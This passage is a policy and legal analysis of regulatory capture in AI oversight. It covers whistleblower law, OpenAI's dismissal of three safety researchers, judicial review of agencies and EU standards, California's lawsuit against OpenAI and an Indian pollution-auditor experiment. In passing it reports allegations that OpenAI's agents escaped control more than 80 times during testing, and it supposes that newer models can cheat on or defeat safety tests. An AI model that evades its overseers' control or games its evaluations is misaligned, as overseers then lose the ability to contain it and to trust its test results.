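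An independent expert on JTC 21, the European committee drafting AI standards, might see several national delegates following instructions from one multinational. The AI Act requires participants in standard-setting to seek a balanced representation of interests, so she could argue that the company is defeating the purpose of that rule. This argument is far from certain to succeed. She would also be reporting the conduct of people whose identities she is supposed to keep confidential under the committee's code of conduct.

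Government testers in the United States have broader rights in some respects than developers' staff. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal employees who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers reports to journalists, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. But the law generally excludes disagreements over lawful policy decisions. If CAISI's director chose a developer's test over staff objections, a tester who thought the choice foolish would need evidence of misconduct or danger covered by the Act to be protected for reporting it.

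AI Office staff have a duty to report possible illegal activity or serious failures of professional conduct, either to their superiors or to the EU's anti-fraud office. This duty does not apply when a colleague sincerely trusts a poor test. British civil servants are protected when they report a danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, but not if the disclosure itself is a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

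### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026, in the clearest recent dispute over what AI safety staff may tell outsiders. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's inquiry. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and had previously led a team at the British AI Security Institute.

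OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations.

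The three gave their own account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Each case is different:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, without saying what he had communicated or when. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the investigation went on.
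- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies sharing any. He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and says he removed sensitive details from documents and kept his managers informed.
- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

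All three deny being the source of an article about a less monitorable model design. They also mention rumours of an accusation involving a board-level memo, and say OpenAI never raised that accusation with them.

OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, according to a later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and was the contractor on METR's inquiry. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but privacy-conscious people also use them routinely, so the setting alone is weak evidence of one.

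METR's role is also disputed. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) paraphrases OpenAI as saying that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which could mean that this work was part of the problem. METR declined to comment to NPR.

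OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and an outside investigation does not entitle every employee involved to share whatever seems useful. The dismissals also came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But OpenAI has refused to give details, so its account is hard to test. If Korbak's instructions were written down, they could show whether he broke a clear rule. His dismissal would look much less justified if he was working under unwritten customs that OpenAI changed afterwards.

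The three also worried about their former colleagues. If conduct that was normal last month could now get someone fired, Korbak and colleagues wrote, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". They asked the company for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations. A research leader at OpenAI replied in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Nobody has measured whether staff now speak up less. The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR, but in November it named METR as an embedded assessor.

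### Would the law have protected contact with METR?

SB 53 probably covers the three as employees, since all of them worked on assessing or managing serious risks. OpenAI is also clearly large enough, as in January 2026 LawAI counted it as the only large frontier developer publicly known to meet the law's thresholds. But telling METR or Redwood Research about even a catastrophic danger would not be a protected disclosure under SB 53, because they are neither government authorities nor managers at OpenAI.

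The subject of the contact is a second obstacle to whistleblower protection. All three describe the contact as ordinary safety work, and none has publicly described it as a report of lawbreaking or catastrophic danger. Someone who explains to an investigator how a monitoring system works may help the public without reporting anything.

If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI could admit in court that it fired him over his contact with METR and still not have broken SB 53, because the law does not protect that contact. He could try other claims, such as that the dismissal violated a fundamental public policy. California courts sometimes find dismissals unlawful on that ground, but it is an open question whether talking to a private AI evaluator would qualify.

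Concerns raised inside OpenAI are a stronger basis for a claim. Suppose Balesni had told a manager that the company was about to train a model it could not monitor, and that this created a catastrophic danger. SB 53 would protect that conversation if he had reasonable cause for the belief. If he showed that the conversation contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired him anyway. The company's investigation file would become central evidence. The public record does not show whether he had such a conversation.

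The federal bill's list of recipients does not include private evaluators such as METR. The EU directive would not automatically protect contact with METR either, because METR is not a public authority. But the directive lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal reporting channel. A European employer could therefore name its evaluator as an official recipient, and staff would know in advance that they could safely report to it.

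Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Sam Altman on 29 October to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also asked what three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. Constantin reports another disclosure cited in their letter. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

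The two employees were right about a danger that mattered, yet SB 53 might not have protected them. Protection would have depended on whether they had reasonable cause to expect harm above the law's threshold. They would have had a better claim if the company had promised such monitoring in its published safety framework, because breaking that promise would violate the law. OpenAI did not mention their warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide for now what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since the warnings did reach the press, though only after the break-in.

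### How often employees expose wrongdoing

Research on corporate fraud suggests that insiders are an important but far from complete source of evidence. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Journalists and specialised industry regulators also found many cases, and no single group dominated.

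In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or having their responsibilities significantly changed. These are the employees' own accounts, and the sample cannot include people who stayed silent because they expected such treatment.

In a later paper, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, the same three economists estimated how much fraud goes undetected. When the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to examine their books closely. By comparing these companies with others, the economists concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The 17% is therefore a share of detected frauds only.

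Money seems to encourage insiders to report fraud. The False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the US government receive a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Dyck and colleagues compared health care, where the government pays many of the bills, with industries where such rewards are rarely available. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere. The comparison suggests that rewards matter but doesn't prove it, because false medical bills may also be easier to recognise and document than other frauds.

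Later studies used stronger designs. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) examined court decisions that increased whistleblowers' financial incentives under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country. Whistleblowers there filed more lawsuits, and a larger share ended in settlements, which suggests that rewards do not mainly attract worthless claims. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the SEC's reward programme, which the Dodd-Frank Act created in 2010 and which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties that exceed $1 million. They compared companies newly exposed to rewards with companies already covered by similar state laws, and estimated that the programme reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%.

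Rewards can also backfire. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) presented more than 2,000 employees with hypothetical cases of misconduct and found that offering money could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people already felt a strong moral duty to report. AI safety staff who are prepared to turn down large sums to speak freely, as Kokotajlo was, may be motivated more by duty than by a possible award.

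None of the three AI measures offers a reward. Staff could still seek one from the SEC if a developer had misled investors, for instance by hiding a failed safety test that affected the value of its shares. But the rewards in these studies come out of fines or recovered money, so there would be no reward for reporting that a company had lawfully persuaded a regulator to adopt a weak test.

### Influence that breaks no law

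An insider who sees fraud usually has a fact to report, such as a false invoice or a second set of accounts. Gradual influence over a regulator is harder to recognise. For example, an engineer at a developer might help a government agency over two years. In the first month, she sends it the company's test of models' cyberattack capabilities. Six months later, an official asks whether the test is still suitable, and her manager tells her to answer that it is widely used, which is true. The following year, the company recommends the same test to a standards committee. She suspects that newer models can cheat on it, but nobody has asked her to check.

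Regulatory capture can happen through lawful steps that never require a developer's employee to lie. She may suspect that a government test is weak but not know that the agency has no alternative, while the official who knows this may not suspect the weakness. To use SB 53, she would need reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities posed a catastrophic danger. Her evidence is that a government test might miss something, so a lawyer could reasonably advise her to say nothing.

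The same engineer would be in a stronger position if the company had already run the check internally, found that the model could defeat the test, and then told CAISSI that the test was reliable. A knowingly false statement to a federal agency about something important can be a crime, even when the company is cooperating voluntarily. Any California employee with reasonable cause to suspect this could report it to a government agency under the state's older whistleblower law. The internal result, the date of the experiment and the message to CAISSI would be much better evidence than her opinion that the agency had grown too close to industry.

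Insiders can reveal useful evidence even when nobody has lied. A developer's employee might know which tests the company considered before choosing the one it offered, or that its own researchers got a higher score from the same model. An agency employee might have a memo showing that a manager refused colleagues' request for a second test because it would annoy the developer. Such records could supply the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require and that published documents rarely contain.

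The law gives little protection to an agency employee who discloses a memo unless it shows a serious abuse of authority or a specific danger, or to a developer's employee who discloses test scores unless they reveal a violation or a catastrophic risk. Even a protected report may reach an official who cannot act on it. California's attorney general, for example, cannot order the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to change its test.

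## What courts can review

A judge can annul a regulator's decision, which no auditor or whistleblower can do. But judges can act only when someone brings a case that the law lets them hear. They mostly examine the reasons a regulator gave for its decision and rarely look into who supplied those reasons.

Suppose an American agency issues a rule that exempts AI models from further safety checks if they score below a threshold on a test of cyberattack skills. Developers drafted most of the test, which checks whether a model can find single flaws in software but not whether it can run an attack over several days. A public-interest group whose members include small hospitals asks a federal court to set the rule aside. No agency has issued such a rule, but the law that would apply to it is well established.

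### Getting into an American court

The group first needs standing, which means being affected enough by a decision to challenge it in court. In Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife (1992), the Supreme Court required a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the decision caused, and that a ruling would probably remedy. The Court added that standing is much harder to show when the government has regulated, or failed to regulate, someone other than the challenger. A hospital would have to argue that the weak test will let a dangerous model onto the market, that a criminal will use it, and that the attack will hit the hospital.

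The group cannot get round this by pointing to the money it has spent fighting the rule. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2024, when medical associations used it to challenge the Food and Drug Administration's looser rules for the abortion drug mifepristone.

Some judges accept an increased risk as an injury if the estimate of that risk is good enough. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge exemptions for a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert had estimated that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop skin cancer as a result of the exemptions. The hospitals would need a similar estimate for AI-assisted attacks, but the government's figures would come from the test the hospitals were challenging. An independent evaluator could supply better figures only if it had been able to test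 the models and publish the results.

Developers rarely have this difficulty, because a company that must spend money to comply with a strict test can challenge it straight away. An agency therefore has more reason to fear a lawsuit for being too strict than for being too lenient, much as Wagner found with pollution rules.

The group must also be challenging a final agency action. Under Bennett v. Spear (1997), this means a decision that completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The hypothetical rule qualifies because it frees models from further checks, but a test report usually would not. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classified second-hand smoke as a carcinogen in a report, the tobacco industry persuaded a trial judge to annul much of it. An appeals court threw the case out in 2002 because the report imposed no legal obligations. CAISI's evaluations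 are similar reports, so neither a developer nor a public-interest group could easily challenge one.

### Inaction and voluntary agreements

Courts are even more reluctant to review an agency's decision not to act. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused. The Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce the law, since an agency has to choose where to spend limited staff and money. Congress can override this presumption by specifying in a statute when the agency should act. The Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency had abandoned its responsibilities altogether. Proof of capture might help a group argue that this had happened, but the group would need the proof before it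 had access to the agency's files.

In Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance (2004), conservationists wanted the Bureau of Land Management to keep off-road vehicles from damaging land that might later become protected wilderness. The law required the bureau to preserve the land but did not specify how. The Supreme Court held that judges can compel an agency to act only when the law requires a specific action. For the same reason, a court would not be able to enforce a statute that only required CAISSI to "promote safe AI". But a group with standing could sue to enforce a duty to test every frontier model within 60 days of release.

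CAISSI tests models by agreement, and no statute requires it to use a particular test or to reject one that a developer wrote. A court would therefore struggle to find a binding decision to overturn or a duty to enforce. The White House accord is even harder to challenge in court, because it binds nobody and the president is not an agency under the law on judicial review.

A group can sometimes turn an agency's inaction into a decision that courts can review by formally petitioning the agency for a stricter rule. If the agency refuses, judges can review the refusal, though they do so leniently. Massachusetts challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars this way, and won in the Supreme Court in 2007. A petition works only if the agency has the power to make the rule, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lacks because it is not a regulator.

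| What the group challenges | Could a US court review it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule that adopts the weak test | Yes | Standing |
| Agency's report on a model | Rarely | The report has no legal consequences |
| Decision not to enforce a rule | Rarely | Courts leave enforcement priorities to the agency |
| Failure to run a better test | Only if a law requires that specific action | Most duties are too general |
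| Refusal of a petition for a stricter rule | Yes, leniently | The agency must have power to make the rule |
| Voluntary testing agreement | Probably not | No binding decision and no duty |

### What the judges would read

If the court heard the case, it would normally rely on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it made its decision. The agency compiles this record and usually leaves out its internal deliberations. The record might contain an email in which a developer proposed the test, but it would not contain the developer's private notes on the test's weaknesses, because the agency never had them.

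Judges ask whether the decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case, Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm (1983), concerned a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The transport department reopened the rule in 1981, citing the car industry's financial difficulties. Its road safety agency then dropped the requirement, reasoning that manufacturers would mostly install automatic belts that drivers could detach. The Supreme Court set that decision aside because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag, but did not rule on whether the industry had influenced the agency.

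Under State Farm, an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that is implausible or contradicts the evidence. The hospitals would have a strong case if a researcher had told the agency during the comment period that a model could pass the test and still run a five-day attack, and the agency had not replied. If nobody had raised the problem, the agency could say that it had weighed all the evidence it had, so a weak test is easiest to defend when nobody outside the industry has been able to study it.

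Courts have made such studies somewhat easier. Since Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus (1973), agencies have generally had to disclose the technical studies behind a proposed rule in time for public comment. In 2008 the appeals court in Washington faulted the Federal Communications Commission for blacking out passages in the staff studies of radio interference that it published. An agency that relied on a developer's confidential results would have to reconcile this duty with protecting business secrets.

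Judges also defer to agencies on technical questions. In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983), the Supreme Court upheld an official assumption that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation. It said that courts should be "at its most deferential"—

the Court's own phrase for a reviewing court—when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. A judge who cannot tell which of two AI tests is better will probably accept the agency's choice if the agency has explained it.

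Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) did not change this. The Supreme Court's decision ended forty years of deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still defer on facts and on policy choices that Congress left to the agency. If a statute required a "reliable" test, a judge would decide what Congress meant by that word, but the agency would still largely decide whether the cyberattack test met that standard. Developers can also use Loper Bright to challenge strict rules. They seldom have trouble establishing standing, so they may use the decision more often than public-interest groups do.

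Courts rarely look behind the official reasons for a decision, but they can order officials to testify if there is strong evidence of bad faith. In Department of Commerce v. New York (2019), the Supreme Court concluded that the commerce secretary had given a contrived reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. Evidence from outside the original record showed that he had wanted the question from early on, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. American courts seldom come closer than this to detecting a hidden motive. But a court would find no pretence if officials sincerely trusted a developer's test.

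Even if the hospitals won, the court would normally send the decision back to the agency, which could adopt the same test with a better explanation. After State Farm, the transport department restored the requirement for automatic restraints in 1984, but planned to drop it if states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws. Congress required airbags in 1991.

### Suits over advisory committees

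If developers had drafted the test as a committee, the group challenging it could also sue under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. Standing is easier to establish in these cases because the Supreme Court held in Public Citizen v. Department of Justice (1989) that being refused a committee's records was enough of an injury. But the Court also ruled that the Act did not cover the committee in that case, an American Bar Association committee that vetted judicial candidates, because the government neither set up nor controlled it. By the same reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum could probably advise CAISI without following the Act.

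A suit has a better chance when the government sets up the committee itself. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act, partly because all its members came from law enforcement. The judge still allowed the government to publish the commission's report with a disclaimer. A similar ruling on an AI committee would expose its unbalanced membership, but officials could keep using the committee's test.

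### Direct challenges in the EU

In the EU, the group would probably challenge a Commission decision to publish the reference of a harmonised standard containing the weak test, since publication gives the standard its legal effect. People can challenge a decision addressed to someone else if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. In Plaumann (1963), a German importer of clementines objected to a Commission decision on import duties. The Court of Justice held that a decision must affect applicants because of something that sets them apart from everyone else. Anyone could import clementines, so he could not sue. Under this rule, harm spread across the whole public gives nobody the right to sue.

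Since 2009, applicants have not had to show individual concern to challenge a regulatory act that requires no implementing measures. A decision to publish a standard's reference might qualify, but the group would still have to show that the decision directly changed the group's legal position.

A dispute over car emissions shows how difficult it can be to challenge a regulator's rule in court. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Commission introduced tests on real roads but let diesel cars emit up to 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre during them, 2.1 times the legal limit of 80. The Commission said the margin allowed for measurement error and gave manufacturers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued. In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the margin because the Commission had no power to loosen a limit set by legislators. In 2022 the Court of Justice overturned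 that judgment, holding that the rule did not directly concern the cities because they could still restrict traffic. It did not decide whether the margin was lawful.

If the court heard the group's case, EU judges would leave most technical choices to the European Commission and look for a manifest error, inadequate reasons or a failure to examine the evidence carefully. They could also consider whether officials had followed their own checklist. The Commission's reply to the ombudsman said this checklist calls for reproducible tests and requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices. A standard that let each developer pick its own questions would be open to challenge on both points.

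### How national cases reach the Court of Justice

The group could instead sue a national authority or a company in a national court, which can refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. A case brought by James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, reached the Court this way after floors cracked in a youth centre it had built. The builder blamed stone supplied by another company, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. In 2016 the Court held that it could interpret the standard because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body writes it. The Court did not decide whether judges can strike down a standard's technical content.

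The ruling made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was "not responsible for the content" that CEN and CENELEC produce, or for how they produce it. The ombudsman asked how this fitted with James Elliott, where the court had relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of standards. In February 2026 the Commission replied that it fully recognised its duty to monitor the process and check the final drafts. It also listed changes it had made since the judgment, including new guidance for officials and a template for requesting standards.

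In Public.Resource.Org (2024), two nonprofits asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Court of Justice held that an overriding public interest required disclosure because people must be able to read the law. The Commission interprets the judgment as covering a standard only after its reference appears in the Official Journal. On that interpretation, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not yet law, and officials must withhold them to protect CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. The public could then read the finished standard but not the record of who had weakened it. The Court has not ruled on whether the Commission's interpretation is correct for AI standards.

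Courts may uphold a rule even when there is good evidence that industry helped shape it. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking challenged the EU's official method for measuring cigarette emissions, which relies on ISO standards that the tobacco industry had helped write. Filters have tiny holes that stay open in the measuring machine, but smokers' fingers and lips partly cover them, so smokers inhale more than the machine records. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the industry's participation in setting the standards did not by itself make the EU's rule invalid. It also refused to consider the studies criticizing the method because they appeared after legislators had adopted it.

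The Court did agree with the foundation on one point, that the standards could not bind the general public because the EU had not published them. But the Court's approach to later evidence would be a serious problem in the AI case, because researchers may discover a test's weaknesses only after governments have used it for years. The group would then have to ask the Commission to reconsider the standard. Member governments and the European Parliament can also object formally to a published standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw its reference.

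### Complaints to the European Ombudsman

EU citizens and residents can complain to the European Ombudsman without proving that a decision harmed them. The ombudsman investigates maladministration, which includes secrecy and badly handled conflicts of interest, and can inspect documents the public cannot see. In the inquiry into AI standards, the Commission obtained papers from the standards bodies for inspection, according to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The ombudsman, who is outside both the Commission and the industry, could therefore examine part of a process closed to most outsiders.

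The inquiry was slow, however. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* dates the complaint to July 2025 and the decision to November 2026, more than 16 months later. The inquiry concerned how the Commission supervised the drafting, so the finding of no maladministration did not settle whether the standards were good.

Another complaint deals more directly with influence. Four civil society organisations alleged a conflict of interest in the Commission's appointment of a Special Envoy for Industrial AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The ombudsman fills a gap here, because a judge would probably never hear such a complaint from an outside group.

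The European Ombudsman cannot force the European Commission to act on a finding. Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission* describes an inquiry into the Commission's refusal to release a report on the social media platform X's compliance with EU digital rules. The ombudsman recommended that the Commission reconsider. When the Commission did not follow the recommendation, she could only confirm the maladministration and express regret.

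### Suits against developers

A lawsuit against a developer can produce evidence that a case against its regulator would not. Before trial, in a stage called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. The documents may include the developer's design notes and internal warnings, which public-records laws seldom cover.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The state claims OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its practices are a public nuisance. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation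 from each defendant, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, so the court-ordered changes would probably matter more.

The suit followed months of investigation, including a formal inquiry that Bonta announced in August and an investigative subpoena he served in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information",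 blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a state attorney general could get no more than this with subpoenas, a public-interest group would have little hope of getting more by asking.

Discovery could show when OpenAI's managers learned that agents were escaping and whether they had rejected stronger monitoring. Internal warnings and replies would help establish whether the company knew its tests were inadequate. If OpenAI argued in its defense that government testers had accepted its methods, its messages to CAISSI might also become relevant. But the judge could limit discovery or keep documents confidential, and a settlement could end the case before witnesses testified.

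Much of the complaint remains unproved. OpenAI and METR have confirmed the break-in, but the state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims it has yet to support with evidence in court. It must still show that OpenAI knew its testing environment was unsafe and that its public promises were misleading. Boone quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and who pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published.

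A court hearing the deception claim would judge OpenAI partly against its own promises. Just Security argues that an AI rule works only if a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. By that standard, the claim is a limited substitute for regulation because it gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, as SB 53's fines do. The nuisance claim avoids this weakness because it concerns danger to the public.

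The plaintiffs in a separate antitrust suit are much further from proving their case. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that this allegation rests largely on public statements. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling for cooperation on a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day.

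Similar public statements do not prove an agreement. Since Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), judges have dismissed antitrust suits before discovery if the alleged facts do not plausibly suggest an agreement. If this suit survived, the plaintiffs could look for records of calls or drafts exchanged before the essay appeared. Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to allow safety talks, so these records could also show what the companies wanted from regulators. But Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. American antitrust law generally protects such requests even when competitors make them together, so a ruling against the companies would provide little evidence of whether they had captured a regulator.

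Tobacco litigation shows that discovery can expose industry influence over a standard if a case goes far enough. Minnesota's suit against cigarette companies, which settled in 1998, made them release tens of millions of pages of documents. In *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001), Stella Bialous and Derek Yach used internal industry documents to trace how an industry research body had shaped ISO's standards for measuring tobacco, the kind of standards the Dutch foundation later challenged. The best evidence of influence over a test came from a suit over the companies' conduct, although no court had asked whether regulators should have trusted the test.

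Someone still has to take such evidence to the regulator. In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, used evidence from Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman in a letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta. It asked him to revisit the deal that had allowed OpenAI to complete its for-profit restructuring (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The trial was not a review of Bonta's decision, so he was free to refuse.

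### Faulty reasoning and hidden influence

State Farm and the emissions case suggest that courts are better at correcting faulty reasoning than at detecting influence. A dispute over the weedkiller dicamba is a good test of that claim, because evidence also came out about what happened inside the agency and the companies.

In 2018 the EPA extended its approval of dicamba products for spraying on genetically modified soybeans and cotton. The chemical had been drifting onto neighbouring fields and damaging other crops. Farming and environmental groups sued, and in June 2020 a federal appeals court annulled the approvals. It found that the EPA had understated the damage, partly by suggesting that farmers' complaints might overstate it when the agency's own record showed that many farmers did not report damage. The judges could find these faults by comparing the decision with the record, without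 asking whether the manufacturers had influenced anyone.

Internal documents produced in a peach grower's suit against Monsanto and BASF showed that Monsanto had expected thousands of damage claims. In 2021, the EPA's inspector general reported that senior officials had changed or omitted parts of the scientists' analysis. The inspector general did not establish that a manufacturer had caused those changes, so even the documents and the report together fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

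The court's correction did not last long either. The EPA approved new versions of the products in October 2020, before the inspector general reported. Another federal court struck down those approvals in 2024 because the agency had not properly consulted the public.

Judges can sometimes detect influence by asking about it directly. In Home Box Office v. FCC (1977), the appeals court in Washington reviewed rules that limited the films and sports that pay-television channels could show, which benefited ordinary broadcasters. The court ordered the Federal Communications Commission to list its private contacts during the rulemaking, and received more than 60 pages describing contacts with almost every party in the case. It set the rules aside, largely because the evidence did not support them, and ordered a further inquiry into the contacts.

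The same court soon relaxed its view, and agencies writing ordinary rules can now usually meet companies in private. But a judge with reason to suspect bad faith could still demand a list of an agency's meetings with developers and ask which developer had supplied the test.

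## Proposals to change who chooses and pays evaluators

A court can send a test it finds inadequate back to the regulator, but it cannot appoint a better tester. Several proposals would act earlier, by taking the choice of evaluator, the payment, or both away from the company being evaluated. Hardly anyone has tried this in AI, and the best evidence on whether it works comes from factory pollution in western India.

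### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays a private auditor, who must measure its air and water pollution in three seasons and report to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

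The audits were suspiciously cheap, however. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost around 40,000. To find out whether different incentives would produce honest reports, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator. They took the 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

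- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

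The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges checked a sample of those factories as well.

Where factories had chosen the auditor, 93% of audits reported airborne particle levels within the legal limit, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly when the factory was not choosing or paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from finding better auditors.

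About six months after the last audits, pollution at factories under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was already prepared to punish. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was less than 50%.

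Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered on its own, but they did not randomize its timing. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group enlarge the estimated fall in emissions. When the researchers cap the highest readings, the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

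The regulator also supported the reform. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, Gujarat's pollution board approved the changes and joined the study team. A regulator that preferred flattering reports might have refused to do either.

### What carries over to AI

The experiment suggests that an auditor's honesty can depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor, even when the auditor risks losing a licence. The same should hold for AI evaluators who need fees or repeat invitations. METR and Transluce refuse developers' money but still need developers to renew their access, so central assignment would matter more for them than central payment.

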